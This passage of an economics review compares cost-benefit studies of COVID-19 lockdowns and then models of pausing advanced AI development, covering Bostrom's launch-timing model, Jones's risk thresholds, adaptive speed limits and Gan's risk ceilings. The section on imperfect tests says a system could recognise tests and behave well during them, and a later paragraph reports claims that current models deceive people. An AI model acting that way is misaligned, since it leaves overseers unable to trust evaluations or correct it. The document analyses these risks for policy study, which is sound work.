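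The number of deaths is doubtful too. Yakusheva and colleagues concede that the earlier studies mostly compare people whose incomes differ for long periods, whereas the 2020 slump was short and relief payments softened it. Someone who has been poor for decades has had worse housing and medical care, and may have become poor because of illness, unlike someone who loses a month's pay and gets most of it back from the government.

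Other researchers assume that much smaller losses kill. The table shows how much lost output costs one healthy year of life in each study.

| Study | Lost output per healthy year | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Yanovskiy and Socol | $67,500 | One and a half times Israel's output per person |
| Joffe | $250,000 | 40% of lost output would have been public spending, which buys a year for each $100,000 |
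| Yakusheva and colleagues | $250,000 to $1.07 million | Studies of income and mortality, at 36.1 years per death |

Yanovskiy and Socol start from what people would pay for safety. They argue that if a thousand people would each accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of death for $1,500, then spending $1.5 million of public money leads to the loss of one life. This does not follow, because taking $1,500 from each of a thousand people doesn't expose them to the risk they would have accepted for it. Their method equates the $30 billion cost of Israel's lockdowns with the life lost in 100,000 COVID-19 deaths. At the American rates in Yakusheva and colleagues, the same $30 billion would cause about 800 to 3,300 deaths.

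Joffe's reasoning is better, since public spending on clinics and sanitation does save lives. But many governments borrowed and spent more in 2020, so any cuts would come later and could fall on other spending.

Evidence from past recessions also counts against a simple conversion. Christopher Ruhm found in 2000 that when unemployment in a US state rose by one percentage point, deaths fell by about half a percent, although suicides rose. People drive less and factories pollute less in a slump, and Layard and colleagues count both effects as benefits of lockdown. Mortality also kept falling during the Great Depression. Yanovskiy and Socol reply that deaths from heart disease and cancer rose slightly faster in those years than before or after, but admit that the evidence is inconclusive. Their stronger example is industrial workers who lost their jobs in the 1970s and 1980s and never recovered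 their position. Decades later, death rates rose in that group while they fell in the general population.

These findings are compatible, because cleaner air and quieter roads help everybody a little while permanent job loss badly harms a minority. They suggest that analysts should estimate deaths from the number of people who lost work for good rather than from total output. Early on, the net number of deaths might well be close to zero or even negative, with most of the deaths still to come.

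### Lockdowns and vaccines in Israel

In *Vaccinations versus Lockdowns to Prevent COVID-19 Mortality*, Arbel and Pliskin (2022) avoided assigning a value to life by calculating how much Israel spent to prevent each death.

| Measure | Deaths prevented | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|
| First lockdown, spring 2020 | 1,022 | $10.6 million |
| Second lockdown, autumn 2020 | 1,970 | $3.1 million |
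| First vaccination campaign, 2021 | 4,750 | $61,000 |
| First booster campaign, 2021 | 650 | $23,000 |

Arbel and Pliskin count the whole loss of output in the period as a cost of lockdowns, including sales that would have been lost anyway because customers were frightened, but for vaccines they count only the direct cost of the campaign. Even after a large correction for this difference, vaccination would still cost less per death prevented. If the second lockdown caused only a tenth of the lost output and still prevented all 1,970 deaths, it would have cost about $310,000 per death prevented, five times as much as the first vaccines.

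This is a strong reason to vaccinate before considering another lockdown, as Arbel and Pliskin recommend. It is a weak criticism of the 2020 lockdowns, because Israel had no vaccine during either of them. A lockdown may have kept some people alive until vaccines could save them in 2021, and a three-month count of deaths leaves out that benefit.

### How much of the gap is about values

The table sets out the main choices each study made.

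| Study | Compared with | Unit | Adjustment for age | Left out | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenstone and Nigam | No distancing | VSL | Lower value for the old | All costs | $8 trillion benefit |
| Thunström and colleagues | No distancing | VSL, $10 million | None | Lasting illness, mental health, schooling | Benefits 1.7 times costs |
| Joffe (world) | Spread to herd immunity | WELLBY | 5 healthy years per death | Lasting illness, schooling, delayed care | Costs 5 times benefits |
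| Miles and colleagues | No change in behaviour | QALY, £30,000 | 10 years per death | Lasting illness, schooling, delayed care | Costs 1.5 times benefits, at best |
| Layard and colleagues | Ending a month later | WELLBY | 6 years per death | Deaths from delayed care | End in June |
| Yakusheva and colleagues | No measures | Lives, then QALYs | None, then 5.64 healthy years | Lasting illness, mental health, schooling | Passes in lives, unclear in QALYs |
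| Arbel and Pliskin | Forecast deaths | Cost per death | None | Illness, schooling, later deaths | Vaccinate first |

Thunström and colleagues can be compared directly with Joffe's version of the Cutler and Summers figures, because both concern the United States and put lost output at between $7 trillion and $8 trillion. Their estimates of deaths prevented differ by a factor of two, but their values per death differ by a factor of twenty, with $10 million in Thunström and colleagues and $500,000 in Joffe. Part of the twentyfold difference is factual, since Joffe may be wrong that the people who died had only five healthy years left. But even with ten years each, his value would rise only to $1 million a death, so most of the difference comes from the dollar value placed on a year of life. At Joffe's $500,000 a death, the policy's costs in Thunström and colleagues would be more than eleven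 times its benefits.

Iwamoto (2021), in *Welfare economics of managing an epidemic*, found a similar pattern across six American and British studies. Apart from the study by Thunström and colleagues, which counts decades of lost output, the studies estimate fairly similar costs per life saved. The values they place on a life vary much more. Iwamoto thinks the higher values are probably too high, partly because someone saved by one lockdown may need another to survive the next wave.

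Facts matter more in the British case. The next table shows how many lives a £200 billion lockdown must save to break even.

| Price of a healthy year | If each death costs 10 years | If each death costs 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| £30,000 (Miles and colleagues) | 667,000 | 1.33 million |
| £70,000 (HM Treasury) | 286,000 | 571,000 |
| £750,000 (Layard and colleagues) | 27,000 | 53,000 |

If a year of life is valued at £30,000, the lockdown fails a cost-benefit test however many lives it saved, because preventing even the 500,000 deaths that the Imperial College model projected with no change in behaviour would not justify the cost. At £750,000, it passes unless it saved very few people. The result depends on the number of lives saved only at values between these, and Miles and colleagues considered numbers from 20,000 to 440,000.

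The £200 billion is also uncertain. *Exploratory comparison of Healthcare costs and benefits of the UK's Covid-19 response* estimated the health benefits of the British response at £1,416 per person, valuing a QALY at £20,000. Britain's total loss of output was £3,075 per person, more than twice the health benefits. But the loss was only £1,455 per person greater than expected with a Swedish-style response, which almost equals the benefits.

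Leaving out illness can also change the result when costs and benefits are close. According to Iwamoto, preventing deaths made up only about half of the total benefit in Broughel and Kotrous's study of the first American wave, *The benefits of coronavirus suppression*. Most of the studies in the table count deaths alone, so they probably understate the benefits of restrictions. Most also omit lost schooling, which biases them in favor of restrictions.

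Better records could narrow the factual part of the disagreement. The medical histories of people who died would show whether they had three years left to live or ten. Comparisons across borders can separate the output lost to government orders from the output lost to fear of infection, provided the analyst makes the same separation for deaths. Linking the tax records of people who lost jobs in 2020 to death registers would let analysts count deaths instead of estimating them from lost income, though this would take decades.

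Data cannot establish whether a death at 80 should count as one lost life or as five lost years. Before the next epidemic, a government could publish the price per life year it will use in an emergency and explain any difference from the price its health service uses. Researchers could inform that choice by asking people what they would give up to avoid a one-in-100 risk of death, which is far larger than the risks behind the usual estimates of the value of a statistical life. Until then, analysts could report the price at which their conclusion changes, as Thunström and colleagues did with their $5.85 million, so that readers with different values can use the same study.

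## Whether a pause on advanced AI saves or costs lives

About 62 million people die each year, or 0.76% of humanity. If safe advanced AI would immediately end all these deaths, a one-year pause would result in 62 million more deaths. To save as many lives in expectation, the pause would have to lower the risk of human extinction by 0.76 percentage points. The exact figure is slightly lower because the people who die during the pause would have survived only if an immediate launch had gone well. If the launch would still carry a 20% risk after the pause, the pause would have to lower the risk by 0.61 points to break even.

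The figure falls further if AI would do less for health.

| What safe AI would do | Cut in extinction risk that a one-year pause needs |
|---|---|
| End all deaths at once | 0.76 points |
| End half of deaths at once | 0.38 points |
| End one death in ten at once | 0.08 points |
| End all deaths after ten years, with later lives discounted at 3% a year | 0.56 points |
| End half of deaths after 20 years, with the same discount | 0.21 points |

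A lag between the launch and the cures matters here only because of the discount. If AI ends all deaths ten years after its launch, a one-year pause still delays that date by a year, and a year's worth of people die as a result. Without a discount, the lag would matter only if other medicine would have saved some of them by then.

Counting years of life instead of deaths can also change the answer. Suppose AI would give each dying person ten more years, while extinction would take 40 years from the average person. The break-even cut in extinction risk is then about 0.19 percentage points. But if AI would make everyone young again, extinction would also take away the centuries of life they would have gained, and the break-even cut returns to 0.76 points.

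### Bostrom's model of when to launch

Bostrom, who compared building superintelligence to risky surgery, takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful launch would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

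(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true of any risk below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%.

The threshold is so high partly because the alternative is never to launch. A 90% risk would pass this test even if one more year of safety work could cut it to 10%. Bostrom's next model therefore asks how long to wait. Let p be the chance that a launch would kill everyone, r the rate at which safety work lowers that chance, m₀ today's yearly death rate and m₁ the death rate after a successful launch. Waiting a year lowers the risk by about r × p. It also loses a share m₀ of the population, of whom a share 1 − p would have survived the launch. The gain and loss balance when the risk reaches

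p* = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r),

so life expectancy is highest if the launch happens at that point. This is the same break-even test as before, repeated at every moment of the wait.

Bostrom assumes that people face a 2.5% annual risk of death without advanced AI. If launching it now carries a 50% risk of catastrophe, and each year that risk falls by 5% of its value the year before, the best wait is 8.8 years, when the risk has fallen to 32%. The best wait is shorter if safety progress is very fast, because the risk soon becomes low, or very slow, because waiting barely reduces it.

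A death rate of 2.5% would mean about 205 million deaths next year, more than three times the actual number. The rate is too high because the risk of death in the model is the same in every year of life. Most people with 40 years left to live will survive the next ten, but in the model more than a fifth of this group die in that time. The table applies Bostrom's formula to both death rates, starting from a 50% risk.

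| Yearly cut in risk | Best wait at 2.5% | Risk at launch | Best wait at 0.76% | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% | 25 years | 39% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% | 28 years | 12% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% | 13 years | 3% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% | 5.7 years | 1% |

The waits calculated at a 0.76% death rate are too long, because the people alive today will die at a faster rate as they grow older. A model with realistic death rates for each age would give waits between these and the ones at Bostrom's rate. Correcting the death rate can also change whether it is better to wait at all. If the risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year, the best choice under the formula is an immediate launch at Bostrom's death rate and a wait of 4.7 years at the actual one.

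### Patience, caution and priority

A 3% yearly discount on future life lengthens the 8.8-year wait to 15.3 years. It greatly reduces the value of the centuries that a successful launch would add, but not of the next few decades, which a failed launch would destroy. The effect reverses if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer. If each year would be ten times as good, the same discount shortens the wait from 8.3 years to about five months, because people are impatient for the better life to begin.

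People may also value their next 40 years more than any 40 years in the distant future. Bostrom allows for this by raising the amount of life a person gets to the power of 0.74, a figure based on studies of health preferences. This lowers the threshold in the choice between now and never from 97% to 93%.

This seems a small allowance for caution. Under the same formula, a man with 40 years left would accept a coin toss between dying immediately and living a little over 102 more years, a bet many people would refuse. The studies covered ordinary lifespans, so they are weak evidence of how anyone values a life of 1,400 years.

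Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off favours launching superintelligence earlier, because the old and the sick may not survive a long wait and the poor have less to lose and more to gain. This conclusion depends on who counts as badly off. If a life is complete at about 70, the old have little left to gain from a launch and the young have the most to lose, so the best wait is longer. Bostrom rejects this view because extra years seem unattractive mainly when they bring illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

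That is good evidence that old people want to live, but it does not show that they have the stronger claim. Matthew Adler defends an ex post version of prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the people whose lives actually turn out worst. If an AI launch fails, those people are the children it kills, which is a reason to wait until the risk is lower.

### An early pause or a late one

The calculations so far assume that the risk falls at a steady rate. Bostrom expects safety work to progress fastest just after developers have built a system they could launch, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it to help with their work. He assumes weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, several slower years and then very little. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It is often better to speed up development until the system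 is built, and in many of his scenarios the best plan is then to pause for some months or a few years.

The arithmetic favours a late pause if he is right about the pattern. Suppose three months of work on a finished system would cut the risk from 10% to 8%. The pause would lead to the ordinary deaths of at most 0.19% of humanity, much less than the two-point reduction in risk. Three months of work several years earlier might lower the risk by much less.

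However, the plan assumes that the burst of progress will happen, and it requires that someone be able to stop once the system exists. Bostrom says the leading developer is at most a few months ahead, which leaves little time for a voluntary pause. If competitors would make stopping impossible, rushing to build a dangerous system in the hope of stopping just before its launch is a bad plan.

Medical progress without superintelligence would strengthen the case for waiting longer. Bostrom estimates that if such progress slowed age-related decline by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would carry less risk of death than a ten-year delay does now. Some critics think he should have included such progress in his main calculation, since the 170,000 daily deaths count against a pause only if nothing else would prevent them. He replies that research on ageing has been slow so far.

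### What the model leaves out

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom counts people's well-being but ignores most of their preferences, such as many people's wish for humanity to continue after they die. Haggstrom also doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He thinks it would be paternalistic to override that refusal on the grounds that people misunderstand their own interests. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He also fears that policymakers will take Bostrom's numbers literally.

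Bostrom writes that his analysis does not support any particular policy and that he leaves future generations for later work. Haggstrom calls this a "deniability clause" and thinks Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish first. Bostrom has defended the person-affecting view as one part of a more complicated morality and argued that governments come closer to serving living citizens than to serving everyone who might ever exist. That is true of most public spending, but few citizens would be indifferent if nobody came after them. Haggstrom's objection is therefore a strong argument against using the results as policy advice, but not against doing the analysis.

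Another objection is based on a footnote where Bostrom allows the risk to mean the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. On that reading, the test also approves a launch that is certain to kill 96% of people and lets the other 4% live for 1,400 years. Most people would call this an atrocity. A 96% chance of killing everyone seems even worse to anyone who cares about humanity's survival, because the 4% who survive the first launch could have children and rebuild.

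Bostrom answers that the threshold shows when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He adds that a lottery of deaths would leave people with extremely unequal lives, and that killing people may be worse than allowing a risky technology. These differences may explain why the certain massacre seems so terrible, but they do not make the gamble acceptable, and it would be wrong to quote 97% as a risk society ought to take.

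The model also treats death as the worst possible result. Some critics fear that a few people could use an obedient superintelligence to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If that is a serious possibility, even a launch that kills nobody could be worse than no launch.

### How much risk could wealth justify?

Bostrom's high thresholds come mainly from longer lives. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk higher incomes could justify. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% for each year it runs and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times yearly consumption per person. The expected loss of life from another year of AI is therefore equivalent to 6% of consumption (1% times six), which is less than the 10% gain, so the year is worthwhile. If the yearly risk is 2%,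 the loss is 12% and nobody should switch the AI on.

As people grow richer, they value their lives more, and running the AI stops being worthwhile once a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption. How soon that happens depends on an exponent called the curvature of utility. An extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much if the curvature is 1, and a quarter as much if it is 2. HM Treasury uses 1.3 when it weights gains by income.

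With a curvature of 1, Jones would stop the AI only after consumption had risen 55-fold, which takes 40 years and brings a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a curvature of 2, he would stop it after four and a half years, when consumption had risen by 57% and the total risk of extinction had reached 4%.

A second model compares never using AI with using it and accepting a one-time risk of extinction at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting.

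| Curvature | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At a curvature of 2 or more, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because consumption can raise welfare only up to a limit. Longer lives justify a much larger risk because, as Jones explains, lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk, since both concern whether people live or die. At the Treasury's curvature of 1.3, his formula justifies a risk of about 15% for growth alone. Jones concedes that his method treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population, and that many people would want more caution about extinction.

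Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, adds a six-month pause to the first model. The pause lowers the yearly extinction risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, and AI then brings 30% growth. With low curvature, the pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk to 0.9%, but lowering it to 0.95% is enough only if the discount rate is also low. With higher curvature, the pause reduces welfare in every case Houlden tried. One reason is that people would run the AI only briefly, so a slightly lower yearly risk saves few lives. The pause raises the value of the future by up to 3.3% or lowers it by around 0.4%, depending on the case.

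*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026), named for the probability that AI destroys humanity, reaches a much stricter result. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, it puts the acceptable extinction risk at 45% for a curvature of 1, but only 0.28% for 1.5 and about 0.001% for 2.

Curvature explains only part of the difference from Jones. The 0.28% figure implies that a year of life is worth about 430 times yearly consumption, more than anyone could pay, whereas Jones uses six times. With Jones's value, the same calculation gives a tolerable risk of about 16% at a curvature of 1.5 and 8% at 2. Growiec and Prettner's near-zero figures are therefore weak evidence for refusing to build advanced AI.

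### Spending money against the risk

A government can also pay for safety work while development continues. The figure of $100,000 per person for removing a 1% risk of death, which appeared earlier, comes from Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* He points out that Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output during COVID-19, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%. Whether similar spending on AI would be worthwhile depends on what it could buy. If s is the share of income a country spends on reducing the risk, the best share satisfies

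s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × V.

Here δ is the remaining extinction risk, V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones uses a V of 180, because $10 million is about 180 times yearly consumption per person. With a 1% risk and a cautious η of 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so the country should spend about 1.8% of its income.

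In his main example, Jones assumes that money can do more to reduce the risk. The risk is 1% over ten years, safety work could remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's national income would remove a quarter of it. The best plan is to spend 15.8% of income every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If safety work could remove only a fifth of the risk, the best share would be 5.9%. Spending nothing is best when the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it, as in a third of Jones's simulations. Nobody has data on how much risk a given budget would remove, so the result is stronger evidence for spending more where useful projects exist than for any particular percentage.

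Shulman and Thornley weigh the costs and benefits of a set of projects to reduce the risk of nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, including better protective equipment and AI safety research. They expect the projects to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. If each life is valued at $7 million, the bottom of the official range at the time, and the total is discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion. About 80% of it goes to Americans already alive, so the benefit would exceed the cost even if the next generation were not counted.

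The 0.1-point cut is a judgement, but the projects would still break even with a cut of about 0.06 points. Most of the money would go towards protecting against pandemics, with perhaps $10 billion for AI, so this is a better argument for funding protection than for pausing AI.

Applying the same prices to a pause shows why economists and Bostrom can reach opposite answers. By Jones's method, a 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk is worth $10,000 per American, or 12% of a year's output per person. A one-year pause that achieved this cut would be worthwhile if it reduced income by less than that amount and had no effect on health. But if AI would have ended all deaths in that year, the pause would cause more than seven times as many deaths as it prevented.

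### Counting people who do not yet exist

On an impersonal view, the interests of everyone who might ever live count. Extinction would then destroy the whole human future, while a pause would delay its improvement. Bostrom notes that his *Astronomical Waste* (2003) showed that very long delays can be best on this view if they lower the risk of extinction. Suppose humanity would otherwise last 10,000 years at its present size. One year is 0.01% of that future, so a one-year pause would be justified if it cut the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, even if that year were worthless without advanced AI.

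Other dangers increase how much a pause must reduce AI risk to be worthwhile, because humanity could be destroyed while waiting for an AI that might have protected it. On this view, another year of waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the AI risk by more than that year's risk of extinction from everything else. Shulman and Thornley cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates that, over the next century, there is a 3% risk that engineered pandemics permanently destroy humanity's prospects and a 0.1% risk that nuclear war does. Together these come to about 0.03 percentage points a year, roughly one twenty-fifth of the 0.76 points needed when only living people count and AI would end all deaths.

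Even modest concern for later generations lengthens the wait. In Bostrom's example where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, living people could wait almost 22 years instead of 8.8 if they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for those who come later. The longer wait would cut the risk at launch from 32% to 16%.

Shulman and Thornley think that a government can't base its policy on the strongest form of the impersonal view, in which the loss of future generations outweighs almost everything else. Such a government would have to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in extinction risk. It might cut pensions and medical care so that it could pay researchers large salaries to stop developing slightly risky technologies. Voters would remove it from office. Shulman and Thornley instead recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which they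 think would reduce the risk by almost as much.

Jones argues that concern for the future can justify taking more risk. If AI brings unlimited consumption and halves the death rate, and utility has a curvature of 2, the highest risk worth taking is 30% at his usual discount rate. When he gives the future much more weight, that limit rises to 91%, because every later generation also gains from longer lives.

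But Jones is comparing AI with a world that never uses it. A pause only postpones the longer lives, so how much harm it does depends on whether deaths during the pause permanently shrink the population. In this example they do, because births rise with population, and a one-year pause needs a cut of up to half a point. In Jones's simpler example, the same number of people are born each year regardless, and the pause does almost no harm to future generations. The simpler example is more realistic, since most people who die are past the age of having children. His argument is therefore strong against a permanent ban but much weaker against a pause that actually ends.

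### Estimates that decide the sign

Whether a one-year pause saves lives depends on the current risk from AI, how much of that risk a year of safety work would remove, and what AI would do for health. The table shows the share of the risk that the safety work must remove for the pause to break even. The last column uses the impersonal view and Ord's estimates of other dangers.

| Risk if launched now | AI would end all deaths | AI would end one death in ten | Only humanity's survival counts |
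|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 76% | 7.5% | 3% |
| 5% | 15% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 7% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 3% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.08% | 0.03% |

Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At those levels, for a one-year pause to save lives on balance, the safety work done during it must remove between 7% and 15% of the risk if AI would prevent all deaths, but only about 1% if AI would prevent one death in ten. A pause limited to the most capable general systems could let work on narrower medical AI continue, so fewer people would die because of the delay.

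Nobody has measured how fast safety work lowers the risk. Growiec and Prettner split the risk into four parts: whether AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, whether it takes over the main decisions, whether its goals conflict with human welfare from the start, and, if not, whether it later goes wrong in a way nobody can correct. If each has a 50% probability, the total risk is 19%.

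If a pause gave researchers time to lower the third probability from 50% to 40% and changed nothing else, the total risk would fall by 1.25 percentage points. That reduction would justify a pause of about two years if AI would otherwise have ended all deaths immediately. A pause that moved the work to less careful developers could raise the same probability, and would then increase expected deaths even if AI did little or nothing for health.

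## Staged release and rules that respond to evidence

The pauses in the previous section had lengths chosen in advance. A government could instead test a system first and then decide how long to wait. Suppose developers have built a system that is equally likely to carry a 1% or a 41% risk of killing everyone. Two more years of safety work would lower a 41% risk to 1% but leave a 1% risk unchanged. As before, 0.76% of people die each year, and a successful launch would end those deaths.

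| Rule | Expected share of living people who die |
|---|---|
| Launch now | 21% |
| Wait two years in every case | 2.5% |
| Test, then launch now if the risk is 1% and wait two years if it is 41% | 1.75% |

If the test is perfect, the third rule is the best because people wait only when waiting helps. But if the test passes more than about 4% of the dangerous systems, launching after every pass causes more deaths than always waiting. An official who knew the error rate was this high would ignore a pass and wait, so a weak test does harm only when people trust it too much. Failing a safe system is a much smaller error, because about 1.5% of people die of ordinary causes during the two-year wait.

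### What a test result changes

Bostrom adds imperfect tests to his model of when to launch superintelligence. When developers first have a system they could launch, its risk is unknown and equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, for an average of 50%. Safety work then lowers the risk, and developers run a test each time it has fallen by another fifth. A system with risk r fails a test with probability r.

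Each test result changes how likely the seven starting values are. A system that started at a 99% risk has fallen to 79% by the time of the first test and passes about one time in five, while a system that started at 1% almost always passes. A pass therefore makes the safer starting value nearly five times as likely as the more dangerous one. The table applies Bostrom's assumptions to the first three tests.

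| Cuts in risk so far | Average risk, no tests | Every test passed | Every test failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 40% | 24% | 64% |
| 2 | 32% | 13% | 56% |
| 3 | 26% | 9% | 47% |

Suppose a government will launch once the average risk is below 15%. It launches after two cuts if the system passes both tests, after six if there are no tests, and after nine if the system fails every time.

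Bostrom calculates the best policy numerically, allowing for what the next test might reveal, instead of fixing a threshold. In most of his scenarios, that policy leads to a launch within a year or two, with longer waits for systems that start out very dangerous. Compared with having no tests, testing sometimes shortens the expected wait and sometimes lowers the risk at launch.

The tests help so much in the table partly because the starting beliefs cover such a wide range of risks. If everyone already agreed that the risk was either 10% or 20%, a pass would lower the average only from 15% to 14.7%. The model also assumes that dangerous systems fail tests more often. A system that recognised tests and behaved well during them could pass every time, so its passes would provide no evidence about its risk. Bostrom adds that testing is valuable only if decision-makers are willing to change what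 they do in response to the results.

### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

Some dangers appear only after many people use a system, or after they have used it for a long time. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) therefore distinguish two ways of learning about them. Learning by doing, the only kind their earlier work covered, means scaling a technology up and watching what happens, which may spread a dangerous technology irreversibly. Learning by waiting means holding its scale fixed while time passes, which delays any benefits.

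In their model, a regulator oversees a firm that knows at least as much as the regulator and has different interests. Suppose an AI system has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and wider use would bring society a gain of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 100 if it is dangerous. Society would lose 12 on average. A firm that received all the gains but bore only a tenth of the losses would gain 6 on average, so it would go ahead.

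An adaptive speed limit caps the technology's scale at each date and leaves the firm free to choose any scale up to the cap. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and revises it as evidence arrives. It might allow a million users at first, then ten million after three months with few serious incidents.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove two theorems about this rule. The first is that if the firm's interests differ from society's in the way just described, no tax, fixed cap or other scheme in their model gives society a better worst case across everything the firm might know and want. A firm with no private information will go up to the cap, which is what the regulator would have chosen. A firm that stops below the cap has probably seen a reason for caution, and that reason matters even more to society, which would bear more of the harm.

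Under the second theorem, which assumes a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule with this guarantee that is also time-consistent, meaning the regulator never has reason to replace it partway through. This is useful because a firm that expects the regulator to replace the rule may act now to influence later ones.

The guarantee protects against a firm's hidden knowledge and motives, but not against the regulator's mistakes. Unlike someone using maximin, the regulator has to estimate the probability that the technology is dangerous, and a regulator whose estimate is far too low will set the cap far too high. The model also includes only one firm, which cannot break the cap, and no foreign rival.

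### A cap on risk and a limit on delay

Because of rivals, many proposals to slow AI also limit the delay. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a regulator who promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay no milestone in AI development by more than 12 months. Catastrophe here means a permanent loss of human control over AI. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how quickly safety research lowers the risk, which nobody has measured.

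The monthly risk in Gan's model is

(h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S).

Here h is the danger of running the current model, k is the danger of each step to a stronger one, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the risk. Without safety knowledge, just running the final model would bring a 94% chance of catastrophe within a month, while the ceiling is about 4.8%. Getting below the ceiling requires nearly six halvings. Even if the lab puts all its computing power into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes about 17 months.

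Development takes 18 months at full speed and up to 30 months with the permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, 30 months is too short and no rule can fulfill both promises.

Gan then describes a policy that does keep them. For 12 months, the lab stops improving its models and does only safety research. It then develops its models as it would have done, a year late. Because computing power has quadrupled by then, this needs only an eighth of the lab's computers instead of half, and the lab uses the rest for safety research. The policy works as long as safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that level, it leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of the AI services they would have received over five years, including all of the value from the first two years.

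Gan reports the risk and the lost services separately, without converting one into the other. This avoids disputes about the price of a life, but a government must still decide whether the reduction in risk is worth the lost services. In this scenario the decision is easy, because the policy removes 67 percentage points of risk. If the risk at full speed were only 5% and fell in the same proportion, the policy would remove about 4.5 points. That is still nearly six times the 0.76 points that would justify a year's delay if AI would otherwise end all deaths, although that threshold does not count the lost services. The policy's value becomes doubtful when the risk at full speed is below about 1%, or when safety research is much less productive.

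The 75% figure, the 18 months and the assumed productivity are based on the views of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan calls these inputs judgments, not estimates, and notes that AI researchers in surveys put the risk far lower. The results are best read as showing how the quantities depend on one another.

Evidence about how productive safety research is would be valuable. A regulator who was sure that the research was as productive as assumed could choose a policy with 7.5 months of pure safety work. Customers would then lose 4.1% of five-year services instead of 13%, and the risk would still be 8%.

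A monthly ceiling on risk also requires a lab to delay longer after bad news, which a fixed schedule does not. If safety research proves half as productive as assumed, a lab that slows down just enough to stay under the ceiling needs 25 months of delay instead of 12. Under a rule that fixes how much computing power goes to safety, the dates stay the same and the risk rises. But a monthly ceiling only weakly limits total risk, since a lab that stayed at this one for all 30 months would run a 77% risk overall.

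Gan's scenario also bears on Bostrom's advice to pause late, once developers have a finished system to study. Under the basic assumptions, a 12-month pause works best at the start, cutting the risk from 75% to 15%, because what researchers learn protects every later model and the lab waits while its models are still fairly safe. Starting in month nine becomes best if stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of what researchers learn early stops being useful. Even then, the final risk is 27%, compared with 30% for a pause at the start. Bostrom assumes a much larger burst of progress at the end, so he and Gan disagree about how much researchers can learn from today's models.

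### When a pause adds risk

A slowdown in which nobody learns anything only exposes people to dangerous systems for longer. One rule in Gan's scenario limits the computing power available for improving models and stretches development from 18 months to 30. If safety research achieves nothing, this rule raises the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 points.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, thinks this objection was right in 2023 but is wrong now. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compares studying the dangers of the 2023 models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can act on their own and deceive people, so researchers can study those failures directly, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good reason to expect some progress, but it does not show how much a month of research lowers the risk,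 which Gan's regulator needs to know.

A pause may also let rivals catch up. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a country six months behind takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. At first, about four-fifths of its progress comes from absorbing the leader's knowledge, but there is less to absorb as the gap closes. The leader can therefore pause for longer than six months before losing its lead. If the rival keeps racing, a monthly risk ceiling can lower the leader's own risk while raising the world's. The ceiling slows the leader most near the end of development, when a rival that catches up would also have very capable systems.

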